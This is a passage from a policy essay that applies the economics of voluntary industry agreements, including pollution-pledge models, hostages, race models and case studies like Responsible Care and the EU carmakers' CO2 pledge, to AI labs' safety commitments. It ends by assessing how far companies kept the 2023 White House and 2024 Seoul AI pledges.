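But Lyon and Maxwell assume that the voluntary effort is an investment the industry cannot reverse. A factory that has installed a filter will probably keep using it, but a lab that has promised to test its models can stop once the campaign for a law ends. Campaigners would then have to pay for a second campaign to revive the threat of a law. Forestalling a law is much more likely to help the public if the firm builds or pays for something lasting and outsiders can see that it has done so.

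Early action by a firm can also make officials less ambitious. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, modelled a regulator who has to work to get a law through the legislature. If a firm voluntarily cleans up a little, the regulator has less to gain from a law and puts less work into passing one, which weakens the threat just before the two sides negotiate.

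Suppose Tern spends $10 million on a voluntary safety policy, and officials respond by letting the chance of a law fall from 30 to 15 per cent. Without a deal, Tern now faces a 15 per cent chance of paying $100 million in total and an 85 per cent chance of paying only the $10 million it has already spent. The most it will agree to spend under a deal, including that $10 million, falls from $30 million to $23.5 million, so the early spending has weakened the eventual deal.

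Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that self-regulation lowers social welfare if a negotiated deal follows, but raises it if the regulator can only seek a law. But if officials can affect the strictness of the law and not its chance of passing, self-regulation makes no difference to welfare.

Deals do most harm when the official who negotiates them is closer to the industry than the legislature is. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, warned that agreements can lower social welfare. In the model, a politically biased regulator bargains with a firm under the threat of a law from a better-motivated Congress, and a deal lets them both avoid the stricter law. If no law was coming, a weak deal displaces very little. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggested that many public programmes may be weak tools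 of this kind, which governments use when political opposition rules out a tax.

### Signing without meaning to comply

Most voluntary agreements with polluters are unenforceable in court. If a firm breaks one, all the regulator can do is ask for the law that the agreement was supposed to replace, and legislatures are slow. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, worked out what follows. The firm keeps its promise only if

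*A* ≤ *δ* × (*C* + *x*)

where *x* is what the firm would spend on lobbying against the law, and *δ* is again the discount factor, here for the delay before the law arrives.

Suppose the law would cost Tern $100 million and lobbying another $10 million, while keeping the agreement would cost $80 million. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a law that arrives in one year has a present cost of $100 million, so Tern complies. If Congress needs five years, the present cost is about $68 million and Tern does better to break its promise. Both figures assume that the law will eventually pass. If it had only a 30 per cent chance of passing in five years, the expected cost would be about $20 million.

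Tern signs in all these cases. Glachant showed that a firm in this position gains from signing any agreement, however strict, because at worst, signing delays the law. A lab's signature on a demanding pledge is therefore almost no evidence of whether it intends to comply.

Lobbying has two opposite effects. A firm may accept a stricter target in a deal than Congress would have enacted, because the deal saves it the expense of lobbying. But a Congress that lobbyists can easily sway will pass a weak law, which is a weak punishment for breaking the deal. *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant 2007), the published version of this work, found that unenforceable agreements can still improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. Labs may well fail the second condition, because a company that expects the next two years to decide who leads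 the market will care little about a law that might arrive in five.

### Hostages

A firm can make its promise more believable by putting up something of value that it loses if it breaks its word. The economist Oliver Williamson, in *Credible Commitments* (1983), called this a hostage. He was writing about trade between companies, where a supplier may hesitate to buy specialised equipment for one customer's order but will feel safer if the customer has put up something that it forfeits by cancelling.

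Whoever holds the hostage may find a pretext to keep it, so the best hostage is precious to the giver and of little use to the holder. Williamson's example is a king who loves his two daughters equally and has to surrender one. He would be wise to offer the uglier, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

By this standard, a copy of a lab's best model would be a bad hostage, because the government might want to keep it. A cash bond is better, as long as an independent arbiter decides when the lab forfeits it and the money goes to a charity or another third party. Executives could also agree to receive part of their shares only after an outside evaluator confirms that the promised tests took place. Those shares matter a great deal to the executives but are of no use to an official.

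A small hostage can be enough to make Tern keep its promise. In the earlier example, Tern could gain $40 million by skipping a test, and unreliable officials had reduced its expected penalty to $36 million. Suppose Tern also posts a $10 million bond, which it forfeits if and only if BIS detects a breach and an arbiter confirms it. BIS detects half of all breaches, so the bond raises the expected penalty by $5 million to $41 million, and Tern runs the test. The bond deters more per dollar than the licence because Tern cannot lose it over an unrelated dispute.

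### The value of waiting

The firm can also put off the decision to accept or refuse. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), compared an investment that a firm cannot undo to a financial option. A firm that invests now gives up the chance to learn more first, and that chance has value.

Suppose a lab is considering a secure facility that costs 50. Next year's rules will either require this design, in which case the facility is worth 120 to the lab, or require a different one, in which case it is worth nothing. The two outcomes are equally likely. Building now yields

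0.5 × 120 − 50 = 10

If the lab waits, it builds only if the rules turn out to favour the design. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, waiting yields

0.5 × (120 − 50) ÷ 1.1 ≈ 32

Building now is profitable, but waiting is worth about 22 more. The lab will wait unless moving early brings it at least that much extra, perhaps from customers who want the protection at once or from officials who reward early action.

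Uncertainty causes the delay here. If the facility were certain to be worth 60, its average value in the example, building now would still yield 10 and waiting only about 9, so the lab would build. The decision also depends on how much of its money the lab could get back. If it could sell an unwanted facility for 40 next year, building now would yield about 28, and a small reward would make that the better choice. Uncertain rules thus push a lab towards reversible measures, just as distrust of the government does.

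Case-by-case bargaining keeps the rules uncertain, which makes waiting more valuable. A lab that has seen its rivals get different terms each month has a reason to wait for next month's terms before signing. An official could easily counter this by promising that any facility built now will count under later rules, as long as the lab believes her. Whether AI companies actually wait is a separate empirical question.

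Competition gives firms a reason not to wait, but mostly in developing models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the same options mathematics to a race for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). In this race, the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hurt all the players, so fear of catastrophe does little to hold any one player back, and each deploys earlier than would be best for society. A lab could rationally rush its next model and postpone the secure building to keep it in.

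### The ratchet effect

Firms that bargain with the same officials every year have another reason to hold back. Soviet planners tended to raise a factory's target after a good year, so managers learned to avoid very good years. Martin Weitzman analysed this in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), and economists now use the term "ratchet effect" for any case in which a firm that shows it can comply cheaply has to do more the next time.

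Suppose BIS grants Tern licences worth $30 million a year in return for one outside evaluation a year, which BIS believes costs Tern about $30 million. Tern can do it for $10 million. If Tern lets BIS see this, it keeps $20 million in the first year, but BIS then asks for three evaluations in the second year and Tern keeps nothing. Tern does better by spending $5 million a year to make the work look difficult, because it then keeps $15 million each year, worth about $29 million over the two years after discounting.

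Repeated dealing thus gives a government a reason to keep its word, but it also gives a lab a reason to hide how easily it could be safer. Officials could promise to hold the terms fixed for several years, but they would then have to give up improvements as testing became cheaper. An evaluator that works with several labs might be a better solution, because it would know roughly what the work costs.

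### Voluntary commitments in a race

The pollution models mostly concern one firm or one industry facing a regulator. AI developers also race each other, and a lab that pauses for testing may lose its lead. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled such a race in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* and asked whether voluntary promises could work in it.

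Two developers compete over an average of 100 rounds, and in each round they share a market benefit of 4. A safe developer pays 1 per round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5, but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Whoever finishes first wins a prize of 10,000, and developers who tie share it. If the risk of disaster is 50 per cent, their average earnings per round work out as follows:

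| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe developer earns | 51 | 0.6 |
| An unsafe developer earns | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Both developers would be better off if both were safe, earning 51 rather than 38.5, but each earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does. At these speeds, Han and colleagues' conditions give this kind of conflict when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. Below that range the developers do better as a pair by being unsafe, and above it safe behaviour spreads without intervention.

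In the model, developers can then promise each other to be safe. A promise takes effect only if both make it. If a developer breaks its promise, its rival or an outside institution, such as the European Union, can punish it by slowing it down. A developer that never made a promise is not punished. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Some promise and comply, some promise and cheat, some refuse to promise, and some promise, comply and punish cheats.

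Voluntary commitments with sanctions did better than punishing all unsafe behaviour. When the risk was low, blanket punishment stopped developers from taking risks that benefited the group, whereas the voluntary system did not punish developers who openly refused to sign. In the lower part of the conflict range, the voluntary system also produced less unsafe behaviour under most of the punishments tried. The developers who punish cheats act safely only towards others who have signed and race against everyone else, so a developer cannot win easily by refusing to sign. At higher risks, both systems worked.

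Without sanctions the promise is not credible, because a developer that signs and then cheats earns 76.2 against an honest partner, compared with 51 for keeping its word, so others copy the cheat. A sanction that cuts the cheat's speed by 1 leaves it at 0.5, slower than a safe rival. It also matters whether the punisher slows itself down. A punisher that loses 0.3 of its speed still moves at 0.7 and stays ahead of the cheat, but one that loses 1 stops, and in that case some cheats survived in the simulations. This favours an outside enforcer over leaving labs to police each other.

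However, the case against blanket punishment is weaker than it looks. The model counts only the developers' gains and losses. In a disaster, the reckless developer loses its earnings but the public loses nothing, so a risk that is "collectively" worth taking in the model might not be if the harm fell on other people. Han and colleagues also assume the enforcer can see clearly who cheated, which officials rarely can.

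### Newer models of the race

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the need for sanctions and casts doubt on how much voluntary safety promises can achieve. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a race model to the Accord, which sets no penalties and leaves each lab free to decide how much of its computing power goes into research. In the model, the Accord therefore does not slow the race at all. The model also implies that labs would slow to the pace of a coordinated industry if each had to publish its discoveries immediately, because none could then gain a lead by hurrying. Checking how much computing power a lab devotes to safety would not have this effect, because it would not make any discoveries public.

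Binding rules can also serve as a commitment. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose system and another that adapts it for a particular use. A weak minimum standard on the second company can lead the first to cut its own safety spending, leaving the product less safe than it would be with no regulation. But well-chosen minimum standards can make the product safer and both companies richer, because each can rely on the other to do its share. Companies in that position should want the law, whereas firms in the pollution models make promises to avoid one.

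People playing a simplified race behave less mechanically than the simulated developers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a version of the game in which an unsafe move advances a player by 1.5 steps and a safe one by 1, and the race lasts nine rounds on average. Each unsafe move raises the chance that the player loses everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players responded to their opponent's last move and were more likely to choose the unsafe move when they were behind. A game with small stakes is weak evidence about a company with thousands of employees, but it suggests that a sanction strong enough to deter the leading lab may be too weak to deter one that is losing.

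All of these results depend on how much the winner takes. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, points out that existing models mostly assume a winner-takes-all race, while advanced AI might support several successful products at once. In Han and colleagues' game, the cheat's payoff of 76.2 comes almost entirely from taking the whole prize. If the slower lab could still sell a good model, cheating would gain less and a milder sanction would deter it.

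## Studies of negotiated programmes in other industries

Models and laboratory games suggest that promises without sanctions are weak, but they cannot show how real companies treat promises they sign publicly. Since the late 1980s, governments and industries have run hundreds of voluntary programmes, most of them to cut pollution, and researchers have measured the results of some. Most of this evidence is about the firm's promise rather than the government's. The better studies compare participants with similar firms outside the programme, because pollution often falls anyway as companies replace old equipment, so a firm can meet its target without doing anything extra.

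### Programmes without penalties

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry, not just the worst companies. The industry's trade association required every member to adopt six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures firms had to have but not how much pollution they had to cut. Each firm set its own targets and graded its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

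King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, about a third of them owned by members of the industry's self-regulation programme. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly. Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report large cuts since joining.

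The slower improvement may not be real. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, although that comparison relies only on the few firms that joined late or left early. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or have already made the cheapest cuts. It is safer to conclude that the programme had no detectable benefit for toxic emissions. It may have done more for worker safety or transport, which the study did not measure.

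No government was a party to Responsible Care, but a government regulator backed a similar scheme in nuclear power. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, inspected its members' plants. It passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission twice, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to spot a breach and have no stake in hiding it. The chemical industry later partly adopted this approach by adding a mandatory security programme with outside checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

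Climate Challenge, which ran from 1995 to 2000, was closer to an AI deal. American electric utilities feared that the Clinton administration would regulate greenhouse gases, so their trade associations negotiated the programme with the Department of Energy. Each utility chose its own commitment and could leave at any time without penalty. The department said openly that a successful voluntary effort might make a law unnecessary.

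Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities. Of these, 62 signed voluntary agreements at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, 21 signed later and 49 never signed. After adjusting for the kinds of firm that tend to sign, they found that participants as a group did no better than non-participants on carbon dioxide per unit of electricity. Early joiners did better, but late joiners did not.

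Early and late joiners had signed for different reasons. Early joiners faced more pressure from their states' politicians, depended more on regulators and had already spent more on pollution controls. Late joiners had spent even less on those controls than the firms that never signed. By the time they joined, staying out was becoming embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

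The result for early joiners is too large to take literally. It implies that a utility emitting an average 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996 would emit 0.204 by 2000 if it joined early, a fall of 70 per cent. Some of that fall probably reflects lasting differences between early joiners and other utilities rather than anything the early joiners did after signing. The finding of no overall effect is easier to trust, partly because an earlier study of 50 large utilities also found no effect in the programme's first years.

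### What rewards and penalties added

The economists Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer collected evaluations of seven programmes in *Reality Check* (2007), and summarised them in Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*. One concerned households in California. The other six concerned firms:

| Programme | Reason to take part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 33/50 (US, toxic chemicals) | Good publicity, fear of regulation | Releases fell by more than the 50% goal, but studies disagree on whether the programme caused it |
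| Climate Wise (US) | Free technical advice | Little or no effect on fuel use, slightly higher electricity use, and no effect at all after two years |
| German cement industry | Nothing at first, later the threat of a law | Fuel efficiency improved no faster than over the previous two decades |
| Keidanren plan (Japan) | Threat of a tax or emissions caps | On track to meet its target, but an economic slowdown had helped |
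| Climate change agreements (UK) | Part of a package with an energy tax | Emissions well below target, but probably only modestly below what would have happened anyway |
| Energy agreements (Denmark) | Tax rebate, repayable in full on breach | Savings of 2 to 8% |

The energy programmes all had effects of less than 10 per cent, typically about 5. The figure for 33/50 was much higher, at 28 per cent, but is also the most disputed. Firms already had to cut some of the chemicals it covered under international treaties, and one study that excluded two of these chemicals found that participation had raised emissions.

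Meeting a target can be a poor measure of a programme's effect, as Germany shows. German industry as a whole had fulfilled most of its climate commitments by 2000, five years early. But the cement industry, the only one with enough historical data to compare its progress with its earlier trend, had just continued that trend.

The Danish programme had the kind of penalty that Responsible Care lacked. Heavy energy users got back almost all of a new carbon tax if they signed an agreement, and had to repay the whole rebate if they broke it. The rebate was therefore a hostage in Williamson's sense. Even so, the savings were small, probably because the firms had promised little, and a penalty for breaking a promise does not make the promise more ambitious. The firms only had to carry out an energy audit and then make the improvements that would pay for themselves quickly enough.

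Stronger incentives led more firms to take part, which increased the total effect even when each participant did little. But Morgenstern and Pizer find it hard to recommend voluntary programmes to a government that wants major changes in behaviour. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine earlier studies and also found disappointing results. According to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), Darnall attributed these results partly to weak goals and noted that firms outside a programme may set themselves harder ones.

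Firms were not randomly assigned to these programmes, so each comparison depends on an estimate of what participants would have done anyway. When the true effect is about 5 per cent, a small error in that estimate can double the measured effect or reduce it to zero.

### The European carmakers' promise

The best-known broken promise of this kind is the one the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) made in March 1998, to cut the average emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. That was 25 per cent below the 1995 level of 186 grams, according to DieselNet's *EU*. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised the same for 2009. The European Commission formally recognised all three commitments.

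The agreement also had a checkpoint of 165 to 170 grams by 2003, which the European carmakers beat by reaching 162.5. But the checkpoint required less than half of the total cut in the first eight years, leaving most of it for the last five. After 2003 the industry had to cut about 4.5 grams a year to keep its promise, but over the next three years it cut less than one gram a year.

Outsiders could see the industry's average CO2 emissions, but an analyst at the World Resources Institute complained in IEMA's *Carmakers fail to deliver on CO2 cuts fuel consumption* (2006) that nobody knew how the companies meant to reach the target. The target also applied to the European industry as a whole, so no single company had broken its word if the average came out too high, and a maker of heavy cars could leave the cuts to a maker of small ones.

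The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) records that European carmakers averaged 152.3 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2008. They had delivered about three-quarters of the promised cut. The Japanese and Korean makers came much closer, at 142.6 and 141.8 grams in 2009, though the financial crisis helped by pushing buyers towards smaller cars.

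The Commission had already given up on the voluntary approach. In February 2007 it announced that it would propose a law, which became the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009). The regulation gave each manufacturer its own target, based on the weight of its cars, so that the average for all new cars would be 130 grams. The targets applied to 65 per cent of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all from 2015. The Commission would publish each manufacturer's result by name.

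A company that missed its target had to pay a charge on every car it sold. Until 2018 the charge was €5 for the first gram over the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A company 5 grams over would pay €235 a car. The European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) gives an average of 150.7 grams for Volkswagen's main brand in 2009, against a future target of 131. At those rates, and without the regulation's allowances, a gap that size would have cost about €2.6 billion a year.

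European carmakers' average emissions fell faster once a law was coming. They dropped by less than 10 grams between 2000 and 2006, then by almost 15 in the next three years. Besides the threat of a law, *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, credits record oil prices and new car taxes for the fuel-saving models that appeared in 2008.

Much of the improvement also appeared only in the official test. *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert, 2020) found that official emissions fell by 14 per cent after the announcement and that carmakers appeared to be adopting new technology twice as fast. But only 30 per cent of the extra progress carried over to normal driving. Reynaert estimates that the law cut real emissions by about 5 per cent, against a goal of 18 per cent. The estimate depends on an economic model of the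 car market, but it suggests that a heavy penalty tied to a weak test mainly leads firms to improve their test results.

Governments also bargained over the law. Germany, whose carmakers sold heavy cars, lobbied for targets that rose steeply with weight, while France and Italy wanted a flat target for all carmakers. Reynaert estimates that a flat target would have cut real emissions by 11 per cent, more than twice as much as the law did. Companies could not withdraw from the binding rule, but governments could still write it to suit their own firms.

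The carmakers also gained time, as Glachant's model of unenforceable agreements predicts. The regulation came eleven years after their promise and took another six to apply in full.

### The Dutch covenants

The Netherlands made negotiated agreements, known as covenants, a main part of its environmental policy from 1989, and soon had more than 100. They differed from the carmakers' agreement at almost every point where it failed:

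| | Carmakers' agreement | Dutch covenants |
|---|---|---|
| Overall goal | A figure the industry agreed to | A national plan approved by parliament |
| Who was responsible | The whole European industry | Sectors, then individual firms |
| Reward for taking part | Delay of a law | More flexible permits |
| Enforcement | None until a new law passed | Civil courts and the permit system |
| Outside checks | Industry's own figures until 2003, then governments' | Increasingly, environmental groups |

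The most important difference was that the government first decided how much pollution the country should cut, and only then bargained with each industry over how to do it. In the chemical industry, each firm had to submit a plan every four years, and received easier permit procedures if the authorities accepted it. FEEM's *Environmental Voluntary Approaches* notes that the Netherlands and Denmark turned targets for whole sectors into thresholds for individual firms, so a firm that fell behind could not rely on its sector's average.

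The covenants also bound the government, which signed them as private-law contracts after parliamentary approval and so could not quietly abandon its commitments. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* argues that regulators need discretion to make such agreements, whereas Levy and Spiller had stressed the need to restrain that discretion. The two views are compatible, since Dutch officials had wide freedom to negotiate a covenant but much less freedom to abandon one.

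Officials lacked the first kind of freedom in Project XL, an American programme of the 1990s. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered individual firms more flexible rules if they polluted less than the law allowed, but Congress had never clearly given it the power to relax its rules, and citizens could sue to block a deal. The agency brought outside groups into the talks to avoid lawsuits, and the talks became so long that for some firms the costs exceeded the benefits. An agency that offers an AI lab lighter treatment could likewise find that it has no authority to keep its promise.

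Germany's government, by contrast, could make believable threats, because the same parties usually controlled both parliament and the executive, and its industries were well organised. Yet most of its agreements were non-binding and undemanding, and environmental groups had no part in the talks. The cement results suggest that trust between officials and industry can produce stable deals that achieve very little.

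The case for the Dutch covenants is weaker than the case against Responsible Care, because it rests on the covenants' design and how widely industry accepted them, not on a comparison of pollution at firms inside and outside them. The Netherlands also had advantages that are hard to copy, including a habit of consultation and environmental groups that the government respected and partly funded. Its enforcement record was mixed. In the 1980s, Dutch officials often preferred to keep talking to polluters instead of taking them to court, and that changed only in the early 1990s.

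### When rules turn into deals

All these programmes had published terms, but much bargaining between firms and officials happens case by case, under rules that look uniform on paper. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, measured how far practice departs from the law. Using two sets of World Bank data, they compared local experts' estimates of how long a firm would need to comply fully with the law, for example to get a construction permit, with how long managers said they had waited.

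Firms typically reported much shorter waits than the law implied, and waits varied widely among firms in the same country. Suppose the legal procedure takes 180 days, but one builder gets a permit in 15 days and another waits 200. An average would hide how officials decide who waits, which is what matters most to both builders. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett conclude that where rules are strict but weakly enforced, they mainly create room for deals.

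This evidence bears on the government's promise. If officials applied a rule evenly, similar firms would wait for similar periods. A wide spread in waiting times means the wait depends on something else, perhaps a bribe or a connection, or just an official's workload. Tern, the hypothetical lab, had the same difficulty with its slow licence application.

The spread is an imperfect measure of favouritism. The experts described a standard case, while the managers' projects varied in size and difficulty, and firms that expected a very long wait may never have applied. The surveys also cover developing countries, where agencies are often short of staff. But they are a reason not to assume that a law would end the bargaining over AI. If Congress passed a demanding testing law and put an agency with too few experts in charge of it, the agency would have to choose which labs to examine closely,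 and the labs would have a strong incentive to bargain over that choice.

### What carries over to AI

AI has some of the features that helped these programmes, such as a small number of firms. When the EPA tried to negotiate an agreement with American paint makers in 1994, the talks failed because the companies were too different to accept a common target. Nuclear operators were fewer and had more in common. Antitrust law may still be an obstacle, as it often limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other, which is a reason for a government to impose them instead.

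A visible regulator also helped the nuclear industry, because operators knew the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. The nearest American equivalent for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with their developers. CAISI could become an informed outsider, but these agreements do not give it the power to stop a release.

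Measurement is harder for AI. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because a federal law made both report their toxic releases. AI has no comparable record of dangerous incidents or near misses that covers every developer. A duty to report would make voluntary promises easier to check, even if the law required nothing else. But carmakers found ways to do well only in the emissions test, even though carbon dioxide is far easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. Labs could do the same with a fixed set of safety tests.

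An average improvement is also worth less when the main danger is a rare disaster. A 5 per cent cut in emissions is a gain wherever it happens, but if five labs test their models thoroughly and a sixth releases a dangerous one, the average level of testing is a poor measure of how safe the public is.

The carmakers' timetable would not work for AI. It took eight years to establish that they were falling behind, and by then an AI lab would have replaced its models many times. AI commitments would need checkpoints every few months, with the hardest work near the start.

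Competition may be the biggest difference. Regulation shielded nuclear operators from much of it, so an operator that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a rival, whereas an AI lab that delays a model might. Governments compete too, and Germany's defence of its heavy cars shows how this can weaken a rule. A government that sees its labs as national champions in a race with China has a similar reason to be lenient with them, which would leave labs with less to fear from breaking their promises.

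## Voluntary AI safety pledges from 2023 to 2026 and how far firms kept them

AI developers have made three main sets of safety promises to governments: at the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. None of the three included a penalty for breaking the promises, so they resemble Responsible Care more than the Dutch covenants. Governments formally promised almost nothing in return, so the record is mainly evidence about whether firms keep their promises.

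### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first set with the Biden administration in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Each company made the same eight promises:

- to have people inside and outside the company attack its models to find dangerous weaknesses, known as red-teaming
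- to share information about risks with governments and other companies
- to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it
- to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report flaws
- to help people identify AI-generated audio and images
- to publish reports on what its models can and cannot do
- to study harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
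- to support the use of AI on major problems such as disease and climate change

The document was three pages long, and much of it was too vague to violate. For instance, companies promised "generally" to protect children and advance privacy but did not define either.

The wording on scope was more exact but left gaps. The July promises covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company could release a model that matched GPT-4 without being bound by them. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best. This brought in companies that trailed the leaders, but a company could still leave out a new model by treating it as a minor one. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without its usual safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model.

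The commitments had no due dates. Companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force, but nobody specified what would happen if those regulations never came. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but left the commitments in place.

### How sixteen companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most thorough check on the pledge. It splits the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own words. One indicator was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, which meant publicly identifying such a team and showing that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. The researchers searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 and awarded a point for each indicator they found enough evidence for. The average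 score was 53 per cent.

| Score | Signed in July 2023 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | OpenAI (83), Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73) | None |
| 50 to 70% | Amazon (67), Meta (67) | IBM (53), Adobe (50), Nvidia (50), Salesforce (50) |
| Below 50% | Inflection (37) | Cohere (43), Palantir (37), Scale AI (37), Stability AI (37), Apple (13) |

(The paper prints Adobe's score as 37 per cent, but its averages only work if Adobe scored 50.)

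The July 2023 group averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent. The researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices fitted the promises better. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association.

These two findings overlap almost entirely, because the July group consisted of those six companies and Inflection. Inflection scored 37 per cent, below the average for the companies that signed two months later. Signing early may therefore have made no difference, and the six large developers may have scored higher because they had more staff and more to publish. Inflection is weak evidence for this, since it is only one company and Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024. But the utilities that joined early in Delmas and Montes-Sancho's study also differed from the late joiners before they signed, which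 raises the same doubt about the effect of signing early.

Scores varied at least as much between promises as between companies:

| What the company had to show | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|
| It reports what its model can do | 16 of 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It reports uses its model is unsuitable for | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
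| Its forum passes on information about risks | 7 |
| It red-teams for every risk listed in the pledge | 2 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| It empowers its trust and safety team | 2 |
| It helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to earn the points for full red-teaming and for sharing information with the government. They earned credit for information sharing through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI.

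### Whether firms kept the convenient promises

Companies seem to have kept the promises that also helped them sell their products. Reporting what a model can do is close to advertising, and the researchers attribute the perfect score on that promise to market forces. Joining a forum takes little effort, and all 16 companies earned the point for it by belonging to the AI Safety Institute's consortium. Fewer than half could show that any forum they had joined shared information about risks.

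The score for labelling AI-generated content was 92 per cent, but it was inflated by the half of the companies that made no audio or image models and earned most of their points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 per cent, still the best result for any promise. Six of the eight sat on the steering committee of the industry body that writes the main labelling standard, so they had promised to adopt a standard they were already developing.

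Model security is an exception to this pattern. A lab's weights are among its most valuable property, so it has strong reasons to guard them regardless of any pledge. Yet this promise had the lowest average score, 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, which is higher than its individual scores allow.) A plausible explanation is that companies protect their weights better than they describe the protection, since a detailed description could help a thief. The researchers accept this, but point out that at least one company earned each security point, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

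Scores based on disclosure can't distinguish a company that neglected a promise from one that kept it without saying so. This is a bigger problem for awkward promises than for those that help sales, which companies want to be seen keeping. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything.

The promise to reward outsiders who report flaws is a better test, because a bounty attracts no reports if nobody knows about it. Eight companies scored zero on this promise, and the average score was 34 per cent. These scores are the study's best evidence that companies actually neglected a promise, although this one suited some of them poorly because they mostly used other firms' models.

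### What the scores leave out

The scores also depend heavily on judgement. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76 per cent. Because companies earned about half the points overall, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The whole team then settled the other 117 through discussion. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the pledge, which suggests that companies could also have read it differently in good faith.

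A company could earn a point while doing something that undermined the promise. Meta's partnerships with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. All points also counted equally, so supporting courses for students was worth as much as having a programme to catch insiders who might steal a model.

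More importantly, the study has no baseline, because nobody has comparable records for AI companies before they signed or for similar companies that never signed. The pledge might have raised OpenAI's score to 83 per cent, or OpenAI might have scored 80 without it. The study recommends that companies report, six months after signing, what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether they changed anything.

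The evidence also stops three weeks before President Biden, whose administration had asked for the promises, left office. The scores therefore don't cover the change of government, which would have been a good test of whether the promises lasted.

In 2024, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven companies about their progress, and six replied. That survey also found that companies had made more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information or rewarding outsiders for reporting problems. It is reassuring that the two assessments agree, but both relied on companies' own accounts.

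### The Seoul promise

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the second pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at an AI summit that Britain and South Korea co-hosted in Seoul. They included the leading American labs, Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable without adequate safeguards, and describe how the company would keep risks below them. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model.

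The last part went well beyond the White House pledge, because it could require a company to give up an entire model. But, much as in Responsible Care, each company set its own thresholds and decided for itself whether it had crossed them.

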